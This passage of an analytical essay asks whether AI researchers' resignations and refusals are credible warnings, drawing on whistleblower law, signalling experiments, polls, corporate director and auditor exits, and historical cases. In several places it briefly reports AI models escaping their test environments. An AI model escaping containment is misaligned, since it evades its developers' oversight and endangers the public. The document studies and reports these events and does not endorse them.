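The main American and European rules protect people who report to an authority much more than people who warn the public.

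California's SB 53, passed in 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against covered employees who report certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the threshold for such a risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

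Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive that summary.

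SB 53 excludes many insiders. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might well have left out Coxon, who worked on pretraining. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that that law covers only reports of legal violations and excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack their models in search of weaknesses.

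The proposed federal law, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a superior. Anyone who suffered retaliation could win back their job and twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill does not offer whistleblowers a share of any fine.

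Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress had passed neither when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They argue that an employee who had foreseen an OpenAI model's escape from its test environment and warned the government might have had no federal protection, because private-sector workers generally have to point to a particular kind of wrongdoing to qualify.

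The European Union's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the act. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example when a breach may put the public in imminent danger. But it covers only reports of breaches, so it does not protect a researcher who reports a danger that no rule forbids.

None of these rules compensates a person who resigns on principle. They cover how an employer treats someone who reports, and Coxon would have lost the same unvested shares under any of them. The original puzzle hardly arises for this kind of refusal, because the person still bears the loss.

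### What a regulator can do that a resignation can't

A researcher who reports in confidence can give documents to a regulator without publishing them. The regulator can ask the company for the rest of the file, which matters because one alarming email out of thousands may mislead. It can question the colleagues who ran the test, and it can order changes. The researcher stays in the job and can see whether the company makes them.

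An official inquiry can also settle disputes that outsiders can't resolve. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell whether she was punished for her warnings. Investigators with access to the company's records might be able to, but a finding of retaliation wouldn't show that she was right about the product.

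The public learns nothing from a confidential report until the regulator acts or publishes something. Outsiders have to trust the regulator instead of the researcher, and a regulator may be slow, short of experts or under political pressure. Publishing the number of complaints would not be enough, since a low number might only mean that threats were deterring people from complaining.

Once a safe reporting channel exists, outsiders can ask why a refuser did not use it, or what happened when they did. If a researcher reports a falsified test, waits six months without result and then resigns, the regulator can confirm to outsiders that it received the report. A researcher who takes the same complaint straight to a newspaper has to explain why. The law may not have covered them, or they may not have trusted the regulator. A researcher who fears that competition will make every company careless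 has less need to explain why they didn't use the channel, since no regulator could confirm that by inspecting one lab.

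## How audiences respond to a costly warning

A regulator can check a warning against a company's files, but most people who hear of a refusal can judge it only from the news. In the example of the lab about to train a new system, outsiders who reasoned perfectly would raise their estimate of the danger from 10 to 25 percent after one insider refused. Real audiences may ignore a sacrifice that should change their estimate, or be too impressed by a sincere person who knows very little. Researchers have looked for both mistakes in laboratory experiments and surveys, and the AI resignations provide some rougher evidence.

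### Paying to be believed

The most direct test of burned money is *Money talks?* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011), an experiment with 220 Amsterdam students. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a random number between 0 and 10, sent a receiver any number as a message, and could burn some of their own points. The receiver saw the message and the amount burned, then chose a number. Receivers earned most by matching the random number, while senders earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded it by 1, 2 or 4, depending on the group.

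On the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for Crawford and Sobel's model, those are biases of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Words should carry no information once the bias reaches 0.25. The table covers the last 20 rounds, when the players had some experience.

| Sender's bias | Senders with numbers above 7.5 who burned anything | Who burned more than 10 points | Correlation between true number and receiver's choice | Correlation predicted for words alone |
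|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 38% | 9% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 42% | 14% | 0.30 | 0 |

Senders preferred sending messages to burning points. When the bias was 1, a sender who had seen an 8 would in theory need to burn 16 points to prove it by burning alone, but nobody in these rounds burned more than 5. As interests diverged, senders burned points more often and in larger amounts, mostly when they had high numbers to report. Those numbers were hard to convey by message alone, because everyone exaggerated and a message couldn't go above 10.

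Senders' messages also conveyed more information than the theory allows. The best-fitting model assumed that senders dislike lying. If AI researchers dislike it too, outsiders have a reason to put some trust in one who warns without resigning. But at a bias of 4, the extra honesty helped receivers little. Their choices missed the true number by 2.45 on average, compared with about 2.5 if they had chosen 5 every time.

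The senders understood what burning was for. In a fourth group, with a bias of 1, senders could burn points but not send messages for the first 20 rounds, and they burned more when they had higher numbers. Once they could also send messages, they nearly stopped burning.

Among senders who claimed a number above 9, those who burned more money exaggerated less, and receivers discounted their claims less. When the bias was 1, the difference in discounting almost exactly matched the difference in exaggeration. When the bias was 4, exaggeration was 1.5 lower for each 10 points burned, but the discount was only 0.9 lower. Receivers may have been too skeptical when interests diverged most, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

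These players learned the true number after every round, and a screen listed recent results from five pairs, so they could find out what burned points usually meant. Someone who reads that a researcher has left an AI company, however, may never learn whether the danger was real. The stakes were also tiny, since 10 points were worth 12 euro cents.

### Learning from the number of protesters

Outsiders also have to interpret what the number of objectors means. Battaglini and colleagues tested their theory of protest on 177 people in a New York University laboratory and 721 people online. A computer picked a gold or a silver jar at random. Each "citizen" drew a ball that matched the jar's color 60 percent of the time, then decided whether to send a message against choosing silver. A decision-maker saw only the number of messages and guessed the jar.

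The payoffs set the level of conflict between the decision-maker and the citizens. In the low-conflict version, the decision-maker did best to choose gold if it was at least 52 percent likely, and the citizens wanted gold if it was at least 45 percent likely. In the high-conflict version, these thresholds were 77 and 13 percent. The theory predicts that protest will be informative only in the low-conflict version.

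Only 12 to 15 percent of citizens with silver balls protested under low conflict, when they had little reason to, compared with 35 to 40 percent under high conflict. Most citizens with gold balls protested in both versions, so a protest was still informative under high conflict, but less so. In the first set of sessions that Battaglini and colleagues report, the likelihood ratio for a single protester works out to about 1.33 under low conflict and 1.18 under high conflict.

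Decision-makers responded more strongly to an additional protester when conflict was low. In the laboratory, with five citizens, a third protester raised the chance of choosing gold by 46 percentage points under low conflict and 7 points under high conflict, though the 7-point rise could be due to chance. Online, the increases were 54 and 34 points.

The online decision-makers responded too strongly under high conflict. At the rates at which citizens actually protested, even five protesters out of five would have made gold less than 70 percent likely, short of the 77 percent that justified choosing it. A perfectly rational decision-maker would have ignored them. Unlike people in the laboratory, the online participants did not see the right answer after each round, which may be why they went wrong. The public has no such feedback about AI either. (Battaglini and colleagues found little sign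 of learning over time when they looked into a related difference between the two groups.)

Since protesting was free, the experiment did not test the effect of sacrifice. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) came closer to doing so. It showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news reports about a demonstration, and varied how many people took part and how united, respectable and committed they seemed. The demonstration changed the politicians' views and what they intended to do. Size and unity persuaded them most, while commitment, the closest of the four to sacrifice, mattered less. If that holds for AI, the 1,134 signatures on the July 2026 letter might sway a legislator more than one researcher's lost shares, even though signing was much easier. But the demonstration was evidence of what voters wanted, and a legislator might weigh evidence about a technical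 danger differently.

### Speaking against one's own interest

*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) is the classic study of how arguing against one's own interest affects persuasion. Students read an interview in which a habitual criminal argued for either stricter or more lenient courts. Others read the same arguments from a respected public official. The criminal was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter courts, but when he argued for leniency he persuaded nobody, and readers moved slightly the other way. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the study to illustrate the general rule that people trust speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

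The criminal gave up nothing by talking to a reporter, so his words were cheap talk, but he was biased in the opposite direction. In Crawford and Sobel's model, too, a warning influences the listener more when the speaker would rather not give it. The students' response was therefore reasonable.

A similar effect appears in politics. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2017) tested ways of correcting the false rumor that the 2010 US health care law would set up "death panels" to decide who received treatment. A correction from a Republican, whose party opposed the law, worked best, and it helped regardless of the reader's politics. Berinsky also warned that repeating a rumor to deny it can make it more familiar and so more believable.

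The effect of an AI researcher's warning depends on whether the audience thinks the researcher benefits from alarming people or from reassuring them. Someone who believes that fear sells AI products will hear an employee's warning as advertising, though leaving without shares might change that listener's mind. Jacob Coxon anticipated this objection, writing in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt," as Axios reports. A listener who thinks AI companies want to reassure people would have found the warning surprising even from an employee who stayed, so the lost shares could add little to its persuasiveness.

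### Experts who act on their own advice

Critics often fault climate researchers for flying to conferences about cutting emissions. In *Statements about Climate Researchers' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Credibility and the Impact of Their Advice*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) tested how much damage this does. In two large online surveys, they randomly assigned Americans to read one of 18 descriptions of a researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home or use public transportation. Readers found a researcher with a large carbon footprint much less credible than one with a small footprint, and they were less inclined to follow that researcher's advice. The effect was large whether or not readers thought climate change was important.

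In a 2019 follow-up, *Climate Change Communicators' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Audience's Policy Support*, the same researchers found that an expert's large carbon footprint also reduced support for the policies they proposed. Experts who had cut a large footprint recovered most of their credibility.

An alignment researcher who warns of extinction while working at an AI company resembles the climate researcher who flies, and Coxon, who built models for three years and then stopped, resembles the one who reformed. The public might therefore believe Coxon more readily than Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic scientist who backed him and stayed. That would often be a mistake, since worried researchers can have good reasons to stay. A climate scientist's flights conflict less with good reasons for cutting emissions, but readers seem to punish the inconsistency anyway. The surveys asked people what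 they would do after reading about an imaginary researcher, so the effect on real behavior could be smaller.

Experts can also take a public position without losing credibility. Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a post by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain statement of findings to a call for a particular policy. Credibility stayed high in five versions and fell only when the scientist recommended building more nuclear power plants. A scientist who broke the law in protest would give up more than one who only posted an opinion, but might also seem less impartial, and the two effects could offset each other.

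In *The Evolution of Costly Displays, Cooperation and Religion* (2009), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that people who learn from others risk being manipulated by speakers who don't believe what they say. Learners therefore look for *credibility-enhancing displays*, actions that would be costly to someone who did not hold the belief. An example is eating a strange mushroom after saying it is safe, which is no sacrifice for someone who is right about the mushroom. Similarly, moving to a safety institute may be painless for a researcher who is worried about risk but unattractive to one who is not.

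Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) tested the theory in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, using a campaign to promote home solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteer organizers who had installed panels through the program recruited 62.8 percent more households than organizers who had not. Keener organizers might have been better recruiters anyway, so the researchers also ran three randomized survey experiments with 1,805 people. Organizers who had installed panels were again more persuasive, because people inferred that they believed in the panels.

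Henrich also meant the theory to explain religion, where the evidence is weaker. *Religious Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Lanman and Buhrmester, 2017) found that Americans who remembered their parents acting on their faith were more likely to believe in God. But believers may remember such acts better, and devout parents influence their children in many other ways. The Belgian experiment also suggests a limit to the theory, since commitment swayed politicians less than numbers did.

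The solar experiments are the closest to the problem of refusal, but they don't show whether audiences distinguish being sincere from being informed. An organizer who has bought panels has probably looked into the costs, so it makes sense to treat that person's belief as evidence. Treating an accountant's belief the same way would mislead people if the accountant had turned down a job at an AI lab because of something in the news.

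### Why Coxon's post spread so far

Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views on X, and Mrinank Sharma's farewell to Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days, according to Lichtenberg. Coxon resigned before any of his Anthropic shares vested, Axios reported the next day. By then his post had passed 115 million views, about 19 times Leike's total and more than 100 times Sharma's.

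Coxon's lost shares can't explain that initial spread, because hardly anyone knew about them. Readers did know that he had given up his job, but Leike and Sharma had also given up theirs, and both had been more senior. He also didn't have a large following on X.

News from that summer probably made Coxon's warning easier for readers to believe in September. Huamani reports that after their models escaped from tests, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered those escapes alongside nationwide protests in July against data centers. Leike and Sharma had no comparable incidents to point to.

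Public hostility to data centers is another possible explanation. Lichtenberg cites three pollsters who found that it became a majority view in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents disagreed that building data centers rapidly was a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. People who are angry about their bills may enjoy sharing bad news about AI companies even if they do not fear extinction. The timing fits Leike better than Sharma, who resigned just as opinion was turning and still attracted little attention.

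Sharma's smaller audience may be partly due to the letter's wording. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter and quoted a reader who said it had "main character energy (and footnotes)." Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade," which is much easier to repeat.

Colleagues' support gave journalists a second story, and Lichtenberg treats it as one of the clearest differences from earlier resignations. The support can explain why the story lasted, but it explains the first few hours less well, because the post was already spreading when colleagues responded.

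Luck is the least satisfying explanation. Coxon's post may have reached a few large accounts early and started an information cascade, with people sharing it because others had. With only three posts and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

Lichtenberg also applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an *availability cascade*. People find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and it seems more plausible still. This can happen to a true warning as easily as to a false one. Outsiders therefore risk counting the same evidence repeatedly. In the running example, someone who heard about one insider's refusal from three friends and treated each report as an independent refusal would end up at about 74 percent instead of 25.

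A view of a post only means that it appeared on somebody's screen. That person may have scrolled past, laughed at it or already agreed. We need polls to find out whether warnings changed anyone's mind.

### What changed in public opinion

The most useful evidence here comes from pollsters who asked the same question before and after Coxon resigned. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. When the same pollster asked again in September, the figure was 53 percent, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A difference that small could easily be chance. Opinion on this question had soured well before Coxon's post, and it did not noticeably change after the post drew 115 million views.

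But the question is about daily life, and Coxon had said today's products are safe to use, so someone could accept his whole argument without changing their answer.

Poll questions about extinction fit his warning better, but their results are hard to compare. In Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), the 61 percent thought AI could threaten civilization. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults in which 53 percent thought AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters called extinction likely in late May and early June 2026. The gap between the last two results is more likely due to different questions and samples than to half the worried people calming down over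 those months.

That makes the September headlines hard to interpret. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after Coxon resigned. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac found 73 percent very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The gap between these figures and Jain's 27 percent doesn't necessarily show that people changed their minds, because being concerned that something could happen is much weaker than thinking it likely. A person who put the chance at 5 percent could honestly report being concerned without thinking the outcome likely.

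Politics may also affect who listens. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent. This gap opened at some point over three years, so a resignation in September 2026 can't explain it. But if people were responding only to evidence about the technology, conservatives' concern should probably have risen too. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll taken on September 18–21.

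Warnings can matter politically without changing many beliefs. In Jain's poll, only 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. Those people already believed in the danger, so Coxon needed to make them care about it more than about prices or health care. Politicians paid attention. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell," Lichtenberg reports, and a former UK Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

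Despite their fears, Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. Worry hasn't kept people from using AI either. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of them still use it every week. That doesn't prove their fears are insincere, since giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

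None of these polls shows how losing his shares affected Coxon's credibility, but a survey experiment could. Researchers could describe a departing employee's warning to all respondents and tell only a random half that the employee gave up shares by leaving. With about 1,600 people in each half, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference in the percentage who believed the warning.

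A better version would also vary what the person knew. Some respondents would read about an insider who had seen the system, and others about an accountant who had followed the news. Everyone would read that the person had spoken out, but half of each group would learn that the person had stayed in the job and half that the person had refused the work. With the figures in the running example, the insider's warning should raise a 10 percent estimate to 20 percent if the insider stayed and to 29 percent if the insider refused. For the accountant, refusing should add less than one percentage point. If respondents raised their estimates equally for both refusals, they would be mistaking sincerity for knowledge.

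## Whether refusals and resignations have predicted real trouble

Surveys and experiments can show whether people believe a warning, but not whether it was right. To learn that, researchers need a field where insiders leave often and outsiders later find out what was happening inside. Finance is the best-studied example. Directors and auditors see a company's affairs before investors do, and lawsuits, corrected accounts and share prices later give investors some idea of what those insiders saw.

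### Directors who leave unexpectedly

*Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) followed independent directors, who sit on a company's board but are not its employees, at 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010. In that time 7,154 of these directorships ended, many through retirement. To set aside routine departures, the researchers built a statistical model that used factors such as the director's age, attendance and other commitments, and the company's recent results, to estimate each director's chance of staying another year. They counted a departure as a surprise if that chance had been more than 75 percent. About 30 percent of departures were surprises.

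| Event in the next 12 months | Average rate | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects its accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholders sue, alleging securities fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Share price has an unusually bad month | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors strongly dislike | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

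Shares in companies with a surprise departure also underperformed those in companies that lost no independent director by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a month over the following year. Shares did not underperform in this way after expected departures.

An increase from 18.8 to 21.9 percent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which is as weak as the evidence from the refusal of the accountant who had only followed the news about AI. The pattern is clear across thousands of departures, but an investor learns little from a single one. The departures that the model counts as surprises include those of people who left for a better job or to care for a sick relative, and outsiders can seldom tell why someone left.

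Losing a good director might also cause trouble rather than predict it. To check, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 independent directors who died, because those directors hadn't chosen to leave. They found no evidence that the deaths led to worse operating results or more bad events overall. That suggests the directors who chose to leave had seen trouble coming. But 124 deaths is a small sample, and the researchers couldn't rule out that losing a director caused unusually bad months for the share price.

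### Leaving to avoid blame

Few of these directors were trying to warn anyone. Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined a smaller set of 361 announcements that did not coincide with other company news, and only two of the surprise departures among them cited a disagreement with management. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Eckstein and Granov, 2024) counted 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives at large American companies between 2016 and 2024, and the companies disclosed a disagreement in four of them. Meta's filing mentioned no dispute when Peter Thiel left its board, but later reports described his frustration with the company's spending on virtual worlds.

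Eckstein and Granov mention two reasons for directors to keep quiet: the risk of legal liability and a reputation as a troublemaker, which can make it harder to get future appointments. But a director who suspects fraud may still gain financially by leaving. Suppose a board seat is worth $250,000 to a director, who would lose $2 million in other appointments if still on the board when a fraud came to light. If leaving in time avoids the whole loss, resigning pays when the director puts the chance of a fraud above 12.5 percent.

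A departure like that reveals what the director believes about the company, much as a refusal does, even though the director gains by leaving and would prefer that nobody noticed. Biologists call such evidence a *cue* rather than a signal, because it isn't produced in order to inform anyone. For example, the carbon dioxide people breathe out is a cue that mosquitoes use to find them.

The director studies therefore support the idea that access makes an exit informative. They provide almost no evidence on whether sacrifice does, because many of these directors probably lost less by leaving than they would have by staying. Employees of an AI company who expected a scandal would have the same reason to leave quietly, and an unusual number of quiet exits from a safety team might be worth an outsider's attention. That reason doesn't apply to employees who expect human extinction, since changing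 jobs wouldn't protect them from it.

### Whether the stated reason helps

Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, compared directors who complained with directors who did not. Their sample was 52 companies where outside directors announced their resignations in the press between 1990 and 2003, and 52 randomly chosen companies where directors left without an announcement. In half of the announcements, the directors said they were busy. Dewally and Peck classed the other 26 as conflicts, though only 12 of these involved complaints about uncooperative management, and in 7 the reason was unknown.

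The conflict companies were in worse shape. Their accounts showed signs that managers had been inflating earnings, and 7 of the 26 dropped off the stock exchange within six months, compared with none of the other 78 companies. Two of the seven went bankrupt and two were taken over.

Yet on average the conflict companies' shares beat the market by 28 percent over the same six months. In the year after the resignation, 58 percent of these companies changed their top management, compared with 33 percent where the director had claimed to be busy and 4 percent where the director had left quietly. Dewally and Peck think that public criticism pushed the remaining directors to act. If so, the warnings helped raise share prices, and anyone who judged the critics by those prices would have wrongly concluded that they were mistaken.

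The gain could also reflect a recovery from an earlier slump, or chance, since there were only 26 companies. The calculation assumed that companies which left the exchange matched the market afterward, which overstates the returns of those that went bankrupt. After a year the average gain was under 4 percent.

A harmless explanation for a director's resignation offers little reassurance. *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* (Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found that directors were more likely to resign when poor results lay ahead, and that they tended to give innocent, unverifiable reasons. Investors reacted, but too little. Versions of the study differ on how much the stated reason reveals. In one working paper by Bar-Hava and colleagues, it had no relation to later performance, and lawsuits were more common after resignations of every kind. In another draft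 of *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, vague or missing reasons were associated with worse results.

Investors seem to care who is leaving. The University of Alabama's *Boardroom Brawls* describes a study of boardroom disputes in which share prices fell further when the departing director worked inside the company.

### Auditors who drop a client

An auditor who resigns has examined the accounts and gives up a fee, so this case is a little closer to expert refusal. Ghosh and Tang (2015) found in *Auditor resignation and risk factors* that in the three years after an auditor resigned, the former client was more likely to face a class-action lawsuit, have internal control problems and lose its stock exchange listing.

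Investors react differently to explained and unexplained auditor resignations. *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms' financial reporting?* (Beneish, Hopkins and colleagues, 2005) covers 109 resignations from the 1990s. The client's share price fell in the quarter of cases where a disclosure mentioned a disagreement over accounting or controls. In the rest, the client's share price did not react, but shares in the same auditor's other struggling clients in that industry rose. The auditor had apparently been reviewing its risky clients, and investors took its decision to keep one as a good sign. Skeptics make the same inference when an AI researcher quits and colleagues stay. The inference is stronger for auditors, because an auditor can drop one client and keep the rest, whereas a researcher who leaves a lab loses the whole job.

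The reaction can also be slow. In *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, Choi, Mande and Son (2019) found that share prices began to fall 60 days before a resignation was announced and kept falling for at least 30 days after. The early fall suggests that investors already knew some of the bad news. *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* reports that when a company corrects its accounts, this greatly raises the odds that its auditor will resign. Investors who have already reacted to the correction should therefore give the resignation less weight.

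How a company replaces an auditor who resigns gives two further clues. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) cites a finding that share prices fell by 2.9 percent when a company announced a resignation before it had found a successor, but did not react significantly when it announced both together. A company without a successor ready was probably caught off guard. Catanach and colleagues (2011), in *An Ex Post Examination of Auditor Resignations*, found that the biggest accounting firms were more selective about taking on clients whose auditors had resigned, and that the clients left to smaller firms had weaker finances and failed sooner. When an expert refuses work, outsiders might likewise ask who was willing to take it over and who turned it down.

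Even in finance, it can be hard to say whether a warning came true. Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro in October 2024, writing that it was "unwilling to be associated" with management's financial statements, and the shares fell 33 percent, according to NBC New York's *Super Micro shares plunge 33% as auditor resigns*. Within weeks, a review committee had found no evidence of fraud or misconduct by the company's leaders, Newsday reported. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) describes what followed, a $2.5 billion case over smuggled Nvidia technology and the arrest of a co-founder. The case concerns smuggling rather than false accounting, and an arrest does not establish guilt. But Ernst & Young had also raised concerns about management's integrity, so its resignation could reasonably be counted as either a correct warning or a false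 alarm.

### David Parnas and missile-defense software

Directors and auditors mostly leave over trouble that has already begun, but David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned over a system that nobody had built. In 1985 the office in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, recruited him to a panel on the computing the shield would need. The panel paid $1,000 a day, but he resigned soon after its first meeting.

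Parnas made a modest financial sacrifice, losing $20,000 a year if the panel had met for 20 days a year. In the dollar model, where refusing is worth $10 million if the danger is real, giving up one year's fees shows only that a person puts the probability of danger at 0.2 percent or more. He also risked the goodwill of the Defense Department, which is harder to value in dollars. His record made the refusal more informative than the lost money did. He had spent years on software for military aircraft and had no objection to defense research, so he would not have refused a project just because it involved weapons.

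Parnas sent eight short essays with his resignation and published them that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and safely assume that it will behave similarly under loads in between, but they can't assume this about software, because one wrong instruction can make a program fail completely in a case only slightly different from one it handled well. Programmers therefore make large programs reliable by using them and correcting the faults that turn up. They couldn't do that with the missile shield, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear attack, against weapons and decoys whose behavior the designers could only guess at, and the battle would be over before anyone could fix an error. Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to work, the country could never have good reason to trust it.

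His argument didn't rely on secrets from the panel. Any experienced programmer could compare it with their own work, and readers who found it sound had no need to wonder about his motives. His sacrifice mattered more to people who couldn't follow the argument but could see that he had turned down money from the program. Thousands of academic scientists also pledged in 1985 and 1986 to refuse the program's funds, but most of them had not been invited to advise it, and they didn't have to write essays like his to sign the pledge.

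Parnas had published his reasoning, so colleagues could answer it. The panel, by then known as the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the designers gave up tight central control and let battle stations work largely independently. It also criticized contractors for treating software as an afterthought, conceding part of Parnas's case. He replied that the stations would still have to share information, and that dividing a system into parts did not make the whole system trustworthy. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

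Parnas later wrote, in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1987), that the scientists he consulted had not disputed his technical conclusions but wanted the program to continue because the money would advance computer science. Outsiders have only his word for that, and the Eastport report shows that some experts publicly disagreed with him.

The United States never built the shield, and the program ended in 1993, so the forecast was not tested in battle. Experts could still examine each step of the argument, and it held up well enough that a congressional agency with no stake in his resignation came close to the same conclusion.

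### The biologists who gave up mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, but living things use only one, such as the left-handed amino acids in their proteins. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Some synthetic biologists, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had hoped to make one.

In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them either. If mirror bacteria could find enough food, they might spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals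 and plants. A technical report of about 300 pages set out the evidence and its gaps.

The refusers gave up a scientific ambition and the chance to be first, but they kept their jobs, their laboratories and most of their research. According to the report, a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, so they weren't close to achieving what they gave up. Many of the other signatories, such as immunologists and ecologists, had no mirror-cell project to stop, so for them signing the article was closer to stating an opinion than to giving something up.

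What the researchers had learned is more persuasive than what they lost by stopping. They wrote that they had begun as skeptics, and those who stopped had been working toward what they now opposed, so a general distaste for biotechnology can't explain their position. The case also crossed too many fields for any single expert to judge all of it, so specialists in immunity, ecology and plant disease each examined the part they knew.

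Other specialists have argued mostly about where research should stop. The article did not recommend ending research on individual mirror-image molecules. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The harder question is whether to build a mirror ribosome, which would assemble these proteins. It would make the drugs easier to produce but would also be a step toward a living mirror cell.

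Nobody can safely confirm the whole warning, but researchers can test parts of it, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules that can't reproduce. If immune systems recognized these molecules easily, the danger would look smaller.

### Peter Duesberg's costly mistake

The refusals of Parnas and the mirror-life scientists look wise, but Peter Duesberg suffered heavily for a warning that was wrong. Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, was one of the world's leading experts on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless. He later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first medicine used to treat it, and warned that doctors were poisoning their patients.

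Duesberg lost his major government research grant and much of his standing, though he did not resign. He repeated the warning for decades, and his sincerity is hard to doubt. His credentials were stronger than those of most AI researchers who have left their companies.

He had suggested that hemophiliacs were falling ill from the foreign proteins in their clotting treatment, and other scientists could check this because it concerned public evidence. Darby and colleagues (1995) compared British patients with and without HIV who had severe hemophilia and therefore all needed such treatment. Deaths stayed at 8 per 1,000 a year among those without HIV but reached 81 per 1,000 by the early 1990s among those with it. Drugs that suppress the virus have since kept millions of people alive.

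South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, included Duesberg on an advisory panel in 2000, while his government was resisting the use of AIDS drugs. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that the delay in providing the drugs caused more than 330,000 deaths. Duesberg was one of several dissidents Mbeki consulted, and the government made its own decisions. Still, a mistaken warning can do enormous harm when people treat an expert's courage as proof that the warning is correct.

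He was expert and sincere but had no private information, so his sacrifice gave outsiders very little reason to side with him against colleagues who could see the same evidence.

### Keeping score when disasters are rare

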